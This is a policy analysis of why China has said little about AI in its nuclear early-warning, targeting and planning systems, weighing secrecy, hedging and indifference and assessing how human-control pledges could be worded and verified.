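China's diplomats treated military AI largely as a conventional weapons issue. Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of the Militarisation of AI and Sino-American Cooperation*, records that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the December 2021 position paper at the conference on conventional weapons. China wrote in its July 2022 working paper, quoted by Su and Yuan, that acceptable autonomous weapons could have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they were always under human control.

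The pattern continued in October 2025. According to Yuan, the Chinese delegation raised military AI in the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons, where it called for restraint in developing AI weapons and warned of indiscriminate killing. Those worries are about machines that attack the wrong people, which is a different problem from a warning centre giving leaders a wrong estimate.

This history could have produced silence on warning and targeting without anyone intending it. The Central Military Commission and the Rocket Force run the land-based nuclear missiles, while foreign ministry officials deliver many of China's statements on military AI. If officers tell diplomats little about how warning data reaches the leadership, the diplomats cannot easily write a policy on it and will tend to reuse existing wording. Officers have little reason to propose diplomatic pledges that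 would restrict their own work. The reuse of "relevant weapon systems" from 2021 to 2026 looks like this sort of habit. But the argument depends on how much information the two sides share, which cannot be determined from the name on a document. The PLA may well review the foreign ministry's texts before release.

The ministry has also dealt with the nuclear side of the subject. Its April 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty included the Lima statement alongside a description of China's nuclear alert levels. Six months earlier, Chinese diplomats voted on the draft of Resolution 80/23 and explained their vote, so somebody had to read a text about human control over nuclear command systems and recommend a response. Inattention is a reasonable explanation for the 2021 paper, but a much less convincing one for the officials who handled that resolution. They may, however, have thought more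 about its request for published doctrine than about warning software.

The foreign ministry also had access to expert advice. Richter's article for the Jamestown Foundation cites Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, the ministry's research institute. In April 2025, Zhang published an article on how AI in NC3 could increase the risk of nuclear escalation. That same month, the ministry sent the UN its submission on military AI, which referred only to "relevant weapon systems".

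Unofficial talks have covered the subject as well. Yuan describes roundtables on AI in NC3, co-organised by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, at which experts from the five recognised nuclear powers suggested that their governments issue a general declaration on keeping a human in the loop. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Tsinghua centre that published Chen and Zhu's report have also held regular talks on AI and international security since 2019. Experts at such meetings do not negotiate for their governments, and their suggestions may never reach a minister. Yuan does see some interest on both the American and Chinese sides in restricting AI in NC3. If he is right, at least some people in Beijing are not indifferent.

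### A literature since 2018

Indifference also seems unlikely given how much Chinese authors have written about AI and nuclear weapons. Chen and Zhu weighed the benefits against the dangers as early as August 2018. As Saalman summarises their report, distrustful nuclear rivals have to guess each other's intentions, and better reconnaissance could give their leaders more credible information. AI could also help verify disarmament.

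Chen and Zhu discuss the dangers at greater length. They write that leaders who doubt their forces could retaliate come under pressure to strike first, or else build more dangerous weapons to restore deterrence. The resulting arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. A defender might protect its forces by attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors, but Chen and Zhu warn that as this competition intensifies, it could lead to accidental escalation and misjudgement, with states forced to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

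Su and Yuan translate passages in which other authors discussed the pre-launch functions in more detail. In a missile journal in 2020, Wu Xiaolong and two colleagues proposed using AI to identify nuclear attacks faster, predict where an enemy might deploy nuclear weapons and improve nuclear command and control. They also discussed more autonomous launchers, which they thought technically achievable. The obstacles they listed were reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust in the system. In 2022, Han Hongtao wrote that machine learning might help armed forces recognise a nuclear attack more quickly and reliably. Two PLA analysts covered target tracking and missile guidance.

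Huang (2020) warned in *Intelligent Weapons* that such weapons would bring new risks even to the daily management of nuclear forces. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai considered whether AI would profoundly affect stability between the great powers.

Some authors recommended policies. One text in Su and Yuan's collection urges nuclear-armed states to sign, as soon as possible, agreements that "prohibit the use of AI technology in nuclear C2 [command and control] systems". Such a ban would go well beyond both the Lima pledge and the promise made by the United States, Britain and France. The text appeared at least a year before Lima, so officials who wanted a stronger position could have found one in Chinese publications.

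But expert writing doesn't show that the government is paying attention, because scholars can publish on a subject for years without any official having to decide anything about it. Much of this literature also draws on foreign work. Saalman finds that Western writing, particularly from the United States, informs the Chinese analyses. The two PLA analysts, for instance, were following a 2019 article by James Johnson in an English-language journal.

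The literature is also mostly about other countries. Su and Yuan found that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command remained focused on China's competitors. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) presents the danger as American, with Washington letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority. It calls for China to improve its own AI-enabled forces and promote global rules. *The Trend towards AI in US Military Strategy* (Liu and Li, 2024) likewise advises China to watch American strategy closely and prepare a response. People who see AI in nuclear forces mainly as an American problem have less reason to ask what rules China needs for its own.

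Still, some of the authors work for the state, and others receive state funding. The Chinese text of Ding and Jiang's article credits a Shanghai government research programme for funding under a project on AI in American nuclear weapons. Parts of the Chinese state have therefore known about the subject for years, but this doesn't show that anyone raised the question of China's own rules with leaders who could decide it.

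Those leaders may also have been too concerned with whether their generals would obey to pay much attention to how military software ranks strike options. Su and Yuan think that Chinese assessments of the risks rest more on politics than on technology for now, and they point to the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army and a reshuffle at the top of the Rocket Force.

### Telling indifference from a well-kept secret

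A government with no policy is hard to tell apart from one with a secret policy, because neither publishes anything. The most useful evidence would be an internal PLA regulation, training manual or purchasing requirement that specified who must check an AI-generated warning or review discarded strike options. Such a document from before the Lima meeting would show that the PLA had a policy and kept it secret. A contract for AI warning or strike-planning software that set targets for speed and accuracy but required no human review would point towards indifference, although a government keeping its options open might write the same contract.

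The wider pledge would restrict China very little, so officials with no strong view might accept it for the goodwill. China's refusals at the REAIM summits and its abstention in New York are therefore evidence against indifference, but only weak evidence, because a ministry without a policy often declines new commitments by default.

A more direct test would be for American officials to ask their Chinese counterparts in private talks who is responsible for AI in missile warning. If an officer from the Central Military Commission gave the same careful refusal every time, China would probably have a settled but secret policy. If different officials gave different answers, or kept changing the subject to autonomous drones, more likely nobody had worked out a position. Internal rules would be stronger evidence than either response, but failing to find any would prove little, because the PLA would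 almost certainly classify them.

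## Evidence of AI in China's warning, targeting and planning systems

Secrecy is the most plausible explanation for China's silence if China has sensitive systems to conceal, hedging if it has an option worth keeping, and indifference if the PLA has barely begun developing such systems. Public sources show that the PLA wants AI for surveillance, recognising targets and helping commanders decide, and that Chinese military researchers have tried using it for missile warning. None of the studies discussed here reports an AI system in service in China's nuclear command network.

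### Grading the evidence

The strongest evidence is that military units already use a system, though outsiders usually learn this from a foreign government or the press. A contract award shows that the PLA committed money, while a purchase request shows only that some office wanted a product. A laboratory paper shows that researchers tried an idea. Claims by newspapers and manufacturers may be exaggerated. The weakest evidence is an analyst's inference that a weapon would benefit from AI, which readers can easily mistake for a report that the weapon has AI.

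The evidence in Saalman's February 2026 survey varies in quality. She collected official documents and technical, media and industry reports on weapons in China, India and the United States, and listed the functions that AI is "thought to be enhancing" in each. She warns that it is not always clear from her sources what the AI does. Many of the Chinese contracts she cites date from 2020 and come from a single 2021 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The PLA's Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in April 2024, placed several of those contracts.

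In a later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on a much larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA issued publicly in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger set, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes data collection and some hardware. They did not count requests by military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. They also say that the requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working product.

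Contract awards are better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related PLA awards from the same two years, which went to 1,560 organisations. Of these, 1,222 won only one award. This suggests many small trials, although state-owned firms and research institutes with long ties to the PLA won the most work.

The other main sources deal more directly with nuclear forces. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) is an annual report to Congress. The department has access to secret intelligence but rarely gives the basis for its judgements, many of which it qualifies with "probably" or "likely". Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* examines Chinese engineering papers, military textbooks and newspapers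 for signs of how China guards against false alarms.

The table gives the best evidence for each function and says whether it concerns nuclear forces.

| Function | Best public evidence | Grade | Link to nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and surveillance | Automated detection and tracking from satellites (U.S. Department of Defense, December 2025) | System the PLA is developing or fielding, by a foreign government's account | Indirect |
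| Early warning | Software that merges sensor data to recognise ballistic missiles (Chinese papers from 2017 onwards, cited by Richter and Tom) | Laboratory paper | Direct, but no report of use |
| Target recognition and guidance | Software to find and track ships, vehicles and satellites (Probasco and colleagues, requests from 2023 and 2024) | Purchase request | Indirect |
| Planning and option generation | Decision-support systems for commanders (Probasco and colleagues, requests from 2023 and 2024) | Purchase request | None reported |
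| Force management | No military system reported | None | None reported |

### Intelligence and surveillance

China collects more imagery than people can easily examine. The U.S. Department of Defense counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance, including 67 launched in 2024. It also gives a figure of more than 359 for January 2024. Adding the 67 launches brings that to only about 426, so the two counts probably use different definitions. The Department reports that the PLA is "investing in and fielding" new technologies that include automated detection and tracking from low orbit. Nothing else in these sources comes as close to a fielded AI system, but "automated" may not mean AI in the current sense.

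The press has made bolder claims. Saalman cites a report that in April 2022 China equipped its Jilin-1 commercial imaging satellite with AI that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. Precision, in the technical sense, is the share of a program's detections that are correct. A program that flagged 20 missile launchers and was right about 19 would score 95 per cent, even if it had missed 81 others. Saalman also describes an AI-equipped satellite that tracked an American aircraft carrier in May 2022, and another, believed to carry AI processors, that was revealed in May 2024 to have photographed an American naval base. Her footnote for both claims leads to a news article from April 2022, before either date, so they need better support.

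Probasco and colleagues found PLA purchase requests for software that would combine optical, infrared and radar images, translate foreign broadcasts and identify submarines from sonar recordings. One request was for a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system". American submarines carry part of the US nuclear arsenal, so being able to find them would matter for nuclear deterrence. But the same software would also help find conventionally armed submarines in a war over Taiwan, the use Probasco and colleagues emphasise.

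The PLA also wants to forecast political events from news, social media and business data. Such a system could affect nuclear decisions without being connected to a nuclear network. If it classified a week of American speeches and bomber flights as preparation for war, China's leaders might raise the alert level before any radar had detected a missile. Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may need new ways of signalling its intentions if Chinese leaders come to rely on such tools.

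These requests modestly support the idea that China's silence is a hedge. The United States, Britain and France have promised human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, and forecasting American intentions could well be such an action. A government with many such projects under way has some reason to avoid the word "informing". The requests also show that China does not generally treat military AI as secret.

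### Early warning

China's warning system is where AI would matter most for a nuclear decision. The U.S. Department of Defense judges that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is similar to launch on warning.

The department reports that China probably added two satellites with infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. These satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the track from thousands of kilometres away. In December 2024, the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, a skill a counterstrike would require. It has also probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, and the department expects its warhead stockpile to pass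 1,000 by 2030.

A missile needs a warhead to serve this purpose, so if the department is right, China would have to have at least some warheads on their missiles in a crisis, and perhaps in peacetime. That would depart from the central storage that Cunningham described in 2019.

The department's account of the counterstrike system does not mention AI. If its detection and alert times are both counted from launch, its figures suggest that software that processed and sent the alert instantly would save at most two and a half minutes. That is less than a tenth of a 30-minute missile flight, or about a fifth of a 12-minute flight from a submarine. AI could help more by distinguishing real attacks from false alarms, which would leave officers less to argue about.

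Richter and Tom cite papers from 2017 and 2018, by researchers with PLA ties, that used AI-assisted models to combine measurements from several sensors and judge whether an object was a ballistic missile. Researchers in two PLA units linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang later designed a recognition system meant to make detection faster and more automatic. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and another team proposed in 2021 to reduce them by combining several successive scans before declaring a detection. According to press reports cited by Saalman, the academy has also worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles.

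Richter and Tom worry that merging the data could weaken dual phenomenology, the American two-sensor rule. China now has both kinds of sensor, so it could adopt the rule. But officers who see only a merged score may be unable to tell whether both kinds of sensor detected the missile or just one.

Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. If officers require both to report an attack on the same day, they will be fooled on about one day in a million, or once in 2,700 years. If a merged score can cross the threshold because of either sensor alone, they could be fooled on about one day in 500.

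The strict rule would miss more real attacks, though. If each sensor also misses 5 per cent of real attacks, requiring both to detect an attack would miss nearly 10 per cent of them, while accepting a warning from either would miss only one in 400. A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground might well prefer the looser rule. In a 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, cited by Richter and Tom, Saalman found that the writers were mainly concerned with missed attacks. American military analysts did not share that emphasis.

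In their summary, Richter and Tom judge that China "likely lacks" the two-sensor safeguard, but their conclusion is more cautious. The caution is justified because they infer the absence of a rule largely from engineering papers, and engineers would not normally publish the conditions for a nuclear launch. Merging data also doesn't rule out a separate check on each sensor. They suggest signs that would point to a safeguard, such as separate algorithms for each type of sensor or evidence that the merged result is only advisory, but they found few of them.

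They also report that a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This suggests the force values speed, though the measures may have been passwords or encryption steps rather than human checks on a warning.

The counterstrike programme is the best evidence against one version of the indifference explanation, in which China has little interest in fast warning because it can wait and retaliate later. The programme also gives China a clear reason to hedge, because human checks would use up scarce minutes in the system it is building. But no source here shows that China has put AI into that system. The papers show that people in the PLA have thought about the problem, which is consistent with either a secret policy or no policy.

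### Target recognition and guidance

Most of the evidence on targeting concerns conventional war. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to recognise ships, vehicles, camouflaged soldiers and objects in orbit. Some requests were for algorithms to help missiles distinguish targets from their background, and a few were for programs to assess strike damage. The researchers describe no request for software to select nuclear targets or guide nuclear weapons.

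Saalman's survey comes closer to nuclear forces but relies more on inference. In the executive summary, she writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile. In the body, she writes only that the missile's ability to hit moving ships "would be enhanced" by AI pattern recognition. Precision guidance need not involve AI, so a reader of the summary alone could easily conclude that China has put AI in the missile, which the survey does not show. She also writes that China's nuclear-capable H-6N bomber and planned H-20 stealth bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion", and that its submarine-launched ballistic missiles do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI.

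A practical reason to expect less interest in AI for nuclear targeting is that cities and airbases don't move, so a missile aimed at one needs only coordinates. But this may be changing. The U.S. Department of Defense believes China is probably pursuing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons for limited counterstrikes on military targets. Some military targets move, and smaller warheads have to land closer to what they are meant to hit.

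### The DF-26 and shared sensors

The DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In one report, the U.S. Department of Defense lists it among China's conventional weapons, with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres, for use against land targets and ships, but also calls it well suited to delivering a low-yield nuclear weapon. Evidence that the PLA wanted AI for the DF-26 would therefore not show that it wanted AI for nuclear war.

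How much would carry over to nuclear use depends on the software. A program that plans a launcher's route or predicts when its engine will fail works the same way whatever the warhead. A program that recognises an aircraft carrier in a missile's last seconds of flight is valuable for a conventional strike but of little use against a fixed base. Software that picks which targets are worth a missile would need different damage estimates for nuclear use, and it would not change who can authorise a launch.

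Sensors raise a similar problem. The U.S. Department of Defense expects China's planned low-orbit satellite constellations to support communications, early warning and targeting together. In Richter and Tom's reading, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* counts the detection of ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as "strategic early warning". They think the PLA wants to detect cruise missiles and aircraft mainly to shoot them down, but an air-defence centre and a nuclear warning centre could still use some of the same data.

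Even then, a model trained to recognise ships would not recognise a rocket plume. But the two missions could share data links, computers and the software that merges readings from different sensors. AI might enter nuclear warning this way even if no one in the nuclear forces asked for it.

Dual-capable systems give China a more concrete reason to hedge than most analysts offer. If Beijing promised that a person would check every target chosen by software for a nuclear DF-26, it would have to decide whether the same rule applied to conventional ones. Applying it to both could slow the PLA down in a war over Taiwan, while limiting it to nuclear missiles would require separate software and procedures. A government might also avoid the subject because no one had worked this out, which would fit indifference as well as hedging.

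### Planning and option generation

The PLA wants AI to help its staff compare courses of action. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the PLA's main operational concept relies on AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces and speed up decisions. The department also says that the PLA wants staff-run wargames that show commanders the likely results of different plans, and that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to improve its wargaming with AI. This use of AI is close to option generation, but it is for conventional campaigns.

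The purchase requests support the same conclusion. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems to help allocate resources, set military objectives and coordinate forces. At least one request was for software to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". They write that these tools may matter more to the PLA than to other armed forces because the PLA sees them as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. That would make automation bias harder to resist, since a staff officer is unlikely to ask which options the software left out if his superiors trust it more than they trust him.

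Saalman also lists several systems with weaker evidence. DataExa, a company that supplies the PLA, advertises an AI wargame called AlphaWar. According to press reports, military researchers connected an experimental system to Chinese commercial chatbots to teach it about unpredictable human enemies, and the PLA uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat work. Saalman also cites research outside China in which language models tended to escalate simulated crises. The researchers suggest that the models' training texts contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Those experiments did not involve the PLA's own software.

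None of these sources reports AI that drafts or ranks nuclear options for Chinese leaders. However, existing tools could be adapted to that use with little change. A wargaming program could help planners decide in peacetime which strikes to prepare, then re-rank those strikes in a crisis.

Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign that the PLA is experimenting. That would fit the hedge explanation, which holds that armed forces still learning what works have good reason to avoid commitments. But the requests would look much the same if leaders were indifferent and junior offices were buying software faster than anyone above them wrote rules for it. The secrecy explanation is weaker here, at least for conventional planning, because the PLA advertised what it wanted.

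### Force management

Public evidence is scarcest on the routine work of maintaining, moving and supplying nuclear forces. None of these studies reports a Chinese AI system for it. Saalman found plenty of Chinese writing on AI for maintenance, monitoring and safety, but it concerned civil nuclear facilities, and she notes only that some of the work could have military uses. The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which she lists among the institutions with nuclear force functions, has published AI research on materials and on simulating debris clouds, but this is laboratory science, far removed from tasks such as scheduling missile crews.

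Part of this gap comes from how researchers looked for evidence. Probasco and colleagues studied command, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests on robotics, engineering and training for later reports. Saalman could describe drones that inspect American B-52 bombers for damage because the US Air Force publicises them. The PLA may use similar tools without mentioning them, or may not use them at all. The gap in this function is therefore almost no help in judging which explanation is right.

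### Nine thousand requests and no nuclear system

The absence of nuclear systems from the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe is only weak evidence that the PLA does not want AI for nuclear warning or planning. Their collection contains more than 9,000 requests, but all are unclassified, and the PLA wrote many of them to attract companies that had never worked with it before. It would be more likely to give nuclear work to established state firms under classified contracts.

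The absence of any trace of a nuclear AI programme in public requests is only weak evidence that no programme exists. For example, if an analyst initially puts the chance of a programme at 50 per cent, and thinks an existing programme would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving no trace in those requests, finding none should lower the estimate to about 47 per cent.

The absence of nuclear requests means more because the PLA is surprisingly open about its other work. Probasco and colleagues found explicit requests for tools to target satellites, jam communications and produce deepfakes. Either the PLA guards its nuclear work more closely, as the secrecy explanation predicts, or it wants AI less for that work, which would favour indifference. Secrecy seems more likely given how China has treated nuclear command in the past, but it explains only why the PLA would hide its purchases, not why China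 would decline to state a principle.

Outsiders will find it hard to extend this analysis using the same documents. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests are no longer accessible online, and they do not cite individual requests because the material is sensitive.

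## Whether a wider pledge could be worded, kept and checked

If China could promise more about AI in nuclear warning and planning without revealing how its systems work, secrecy would explain less of its silence. Whether it could depends largely on the wording. A promise about which sensors must agree, for example, might show an enemy which ones to attack first.

### What others have asked for

The most modest proposal is a joint declaration by the five recognised nuclear powers. Yuan recommends extending to all five the promises that two or three governments have made about "human control in decisions over nuclear use". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also want explicit confirmation from the five, which so far accept the principle only as an implicit norm. China could easily sign such a text, because it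 would go no further than what China agreed to in Lima. The declaration would need something like the American, British and French phrase about "informing" decisions to cover pre-launch functions. Russia, which has called such commitments premature, might refuse that wording before China had to take a position.

Some countries without nuclear weapons have a different objection. Su and colleagues report that officials from these countries have said privately that stressing human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been a natural place for a five-power text, but it ended without an agreed outcome, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). These conferences normally take place every five years.

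Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrine. Su and colleagues similarly suggest that each nuclear-armed state issue a national declaration outlining its strategy for integrating AI, perhaps with the UN Security Council's endorsement. China has a veto in the Council, so it might prefer that route to a resolution drafted by Mexico. But publishing such a strategy would reveal more than stating a principle, because it would show what the state plans to build.

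Other proposals would ban particular uses. Yuan wants binding agreements to stop AI in NC3 from playing "any role in making nuclear use decisions". Read strictly, this wording would bar leaders from using any warning that AI had helped to classify, which would go much further than the American pledge. Su and colleagues propose a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It might have to include all dual-capable platforms so that states could not evade it by calling a weapon conventional, but it would not cover warning or planning software.

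Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks published their own proposals in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that neither country let AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. The rules about attacks should suit China, which fears such attacks, but they would not restrict the AI each country uses in its own command system.

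Exchanges on testing would come closer to pre-launch functions. Su and colleagues suggest common ways of assessing AI risks in nuclear forces, and compare this with past cooperation on permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. Perry World House argues that much of the technology is commercial, so its testing standards are already partly public and easier to cite in an agreement than those of a classified programme. Two governments could, for example, adopt a published method for measuring false alarms without saying which models they had tested. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wants criteria for when and how to keep humans in the loop on "all nuclear-related processes". Washington would need such criteria before it could ask Beijing to match them.

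China has already accepted an incident channel. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither the channel nor the accompanying dialogue includes verification or enforcement. She classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to improve communication and transparency between rivals. The channel does not limit what software China uses, but a call could correct the software's mistakes if the other side answered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, has questioned the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

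### One missile track, three rules

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese infrared satellite detects a bright, moving point over the United States. Software classifies it as a ballistic missile heading for a Chinese silo field, with 93 per cent probability. The alert reaches a command centre four minutes after the apparent launch. A real missile would land 30 minutes after launch, and China needs five minutes to send an order and fire, so leaders who wanted to launch before impact would have to decide by minute 25. The bright point might be a missile, a rocket carrying a satellite into orbit, or sunlight on high cloud.

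The three rules below are also invented, to show what different wordings would do.

A wider pledge could read, *"A person must confirm any automated warning of a missile attack before it goes to national leaders."* Horowitz (2026) suggests something close to this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where he names agreements on human involvement in early warning as a possible shared interest of China and the United States. The rule would forbid software to send an alert directly to leaders, but AI could still do all the classifying. The word "automated" avoids an argument about what counts as AI. Applying the rule to warnings rather than to a class of equipment also makes it harder to evade. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, as Saltini and colleagues note, so a government could exempt a shared radar from a rule about "nuclear systems"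 by calling it an air-defence radar.

If confirmation took one minute, the leaders would have 20 minutes to decide instead of 21. The word "confirm" is the weak point, because an officer who sees a score of 93 per cent on a screen and presses a button has arguably confirmed the warning. A stricter version would require the officer to judge the satellite data before seeing the score. Su and colleagues cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a partly automated warning system reported American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Giving officers the authority to reject a warning would not ensure that they question what the screen shows.

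This rule would disclose almost nothing. Foreign governments already assume that officers work in China's warning centres, and the rule would not reveal whether China uses AI there because it would apply equally to older computers. Outsiders could check it only through espionage or any training material that China published.

*No missile warning counts as valid until two independent types of sensor have detected the attack.* This rule would forbid leaders to act on a satellite warning alone, or on a combined score that one sensor could push over the threshold. It would catch a false alarm caused by sunlight on cloud, because radar would detect nothing there. It would help less with a satellite launch, since both sensors would correctly detect a rocket. The radar track could show the rocket climbing towards orbit, but someone would still have to interpret it correctly.

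The rule would cause a much longer delay. If the radar first detected the object at minute 12, the leaders would have 13 minutes to decide. If a submarine-launched missile were due to land at minute 12, they would have to decide by minute 7. If the radar detected that missile at minute 8, the rule would prevent China from launching before impact.

This rule would also disclose the most. An enemy would know that blinding China's radars would prevent China from validating a warning, however clear the satellite picture was. China could make an exception if an enemy had destroyed one type of sensor, but then a false alarm during a radar failure might be mistaken for an attack. The disclosure would matter less if China meant to wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating.

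Outsiders could partly check this rule. They can count satellites and photograph large radars, so they could often tell whether China was able to follow the rule for missiles from a given direction, but not whether officers actually waited for the second sensor.

A wider pledge could be worded "AI will not rank the nuclear options that staff put before leaders." This rule would forbid a program that scored 40 options and passed on the top three. It would not stop software from mistaking sunlight for a missile and sending the warning to leaders unchecked, because it would apply a few minutes later, when staff drew up responses.

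A pledge not to let AI rank the options shown to leaders would be easy to evade unless it were carefully drafted. A program that deleted 37 of 40 options and listed the other three alphabetically would not have ranked what the leaders saw, so the pledge would have to cover deletion too. A spreadsheet that sorted strikes by damage expectancy would not be AI under most definitions, but it would still rank options that delay launch lower. A ban on all automated ranking would cover the spreadsheet, but it would also forbid simple tools that planning staffs probably already rely on.

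The rule would reveal only that people rank the options and that China had given up one way to speed up planning. It would be the hardest of the three to check. The program could run on a single classified laptop and an officer could retype its list, so even an inspector in the room would see only a page of options.

China could therefore adopt the first or third rule without giving an enemy much help. Secrecy is a good reason to refuse the second rule, but not the other two.

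### Promises about software nobody can see

Analysts cannot tell from satellite pictures which program runs in a warning centre, as they can count missile silos. Nuclear powers are unlikely to admit inspectors, who might learn how to fool the system, and a technician could install a different version after an inspection. According to ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), countries that favour nuclear disarmament argue that rivalry worsens because nuclear-armed states cannot verify how far each other's use of AI has gone.

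A promise that is easy to break is also weak evidence of a government's intentions. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China means to keep people checking its warnings. If a government that meant to do so would sign a pledge 80 per cent of the time, and one that did not would sign 60 per cent of the time, China's signature should raise the analyst's estimate only to 57 per cent. In a passage of *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that Su and colleagues quote, Saltini and Pan (2024) write that without benchmarks and governance frameworks such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A pledge that created this illusion could be worse than no pledge if it led governments to stop asking about the risk.

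However, a promise can change what a government does. If Beijing adopted the two-sensor rule, a contractor would have to build separate displays for satellite and radar data, and anyone who later wanted to remove them would have to justify it inside the PLA. Instructors could train officers to reject a high score, and an officer under pressure from a superior could cite the rule. None of this requires disclosure. Su and colleagues note that regulators can impose stricter standards on AI even in classified settings, and China itself has proposed managing riskier uses more closely. There may also be time for rules to influence design. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement made now to govern capabilities that will keep changing for years.

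A state also has its own reasons to guard against false alarms. If China mistook sunlight on clouds for a missile launch and fired, it would start a nuclear war whether or not the United States checked its own warnings. A promise to check warnings therefore depends less on trust than a limit on missile numbers does, because one side can gain by cheating on a limit. But the promise would be hardest to keep in a crisis, when leaders feared losing their missiles on the ground.

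China is poorly placed to argue that unverifiable promises are worthless, because it asks other countries to believe its no-first-use policy. Outsiders have never been able to verify that policy, although China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles gave them some physical evidence for it. Compliance with a rule about software would leave no such evidence. Su and colleagues suggest regulating behaviour instead of banning technology, and cite the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea as one model. China joined a voluntary code for naval encounters in 2014. A captain can see when another ship breaks the rules, but nobody outside a Chinese warning centre can see whether an officer reads an alert before approving it.

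Supporters of the Lima statement make modest claims for it. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment in 2024, called it "a valuable first step" two years later in War on the Rocks. Their case would be stronger if the pledge set out a procedure, such as building warning systems that show two sensors separately or teaching officers to read the data before the score. Engineers and instructors could follow such a procedure, but the phrase "human control" alone is too vague for them to act on.

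### What China would accept

The three explanations lead to different guesses about how Beijing would answer if Washington offered to accept the same commitment.

| Commitment | If secrecy explains the silence | If China is hedging | If China is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-power statement no wider than Lima | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A person confirms automated warnings | Probably accept, but decline to discuss details | Accept only if "confirm" stays vague | Accept if a foreign leader presses for it |
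| Two types of sensor must agree | Refuse | Refuse | No ready answer |
| No AI-ranked options | Probably accept, but decline to discuss details | Refuse | Accept if a foreign leader presses for it |
| Published doctrine on AI in NC3 | Publish a principle at most | Publish something vague at most | Put it off |
| Exchange on testing | Accept for civilian models only | Accept if it sets no limits | Accept if others organise it |
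| Incident channel | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Offering China the rules on confirming warnings and ranking options would best help explain its silence, because they would restrict China while revealing little. If Beijing studied both rules and firmly refused them, that would suggest its silence is a hedge rather than an effort to protect secrets. If it accepted them, a hedge would be less likely, but secrecy and indifference would both remain possible explanations. If China were bargaining, it would ask for something in return, perhaps an American promise not to direct AI-enabled attacks at Chinese nuclear command.

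Neither China nor the United States is known to have proposed a wider pledge to the other. In May 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, the US State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to declare that autonomous AI would not decide on nuclear use. China made a pledge of that scope in Lima six months later, which is consistent with all three explanations for its silence. Its refusal to endorse the Seoul text is the closest thing to a real test of those explanations. The refusal best fits the explanation that China is hedging, but it is weak evidence.

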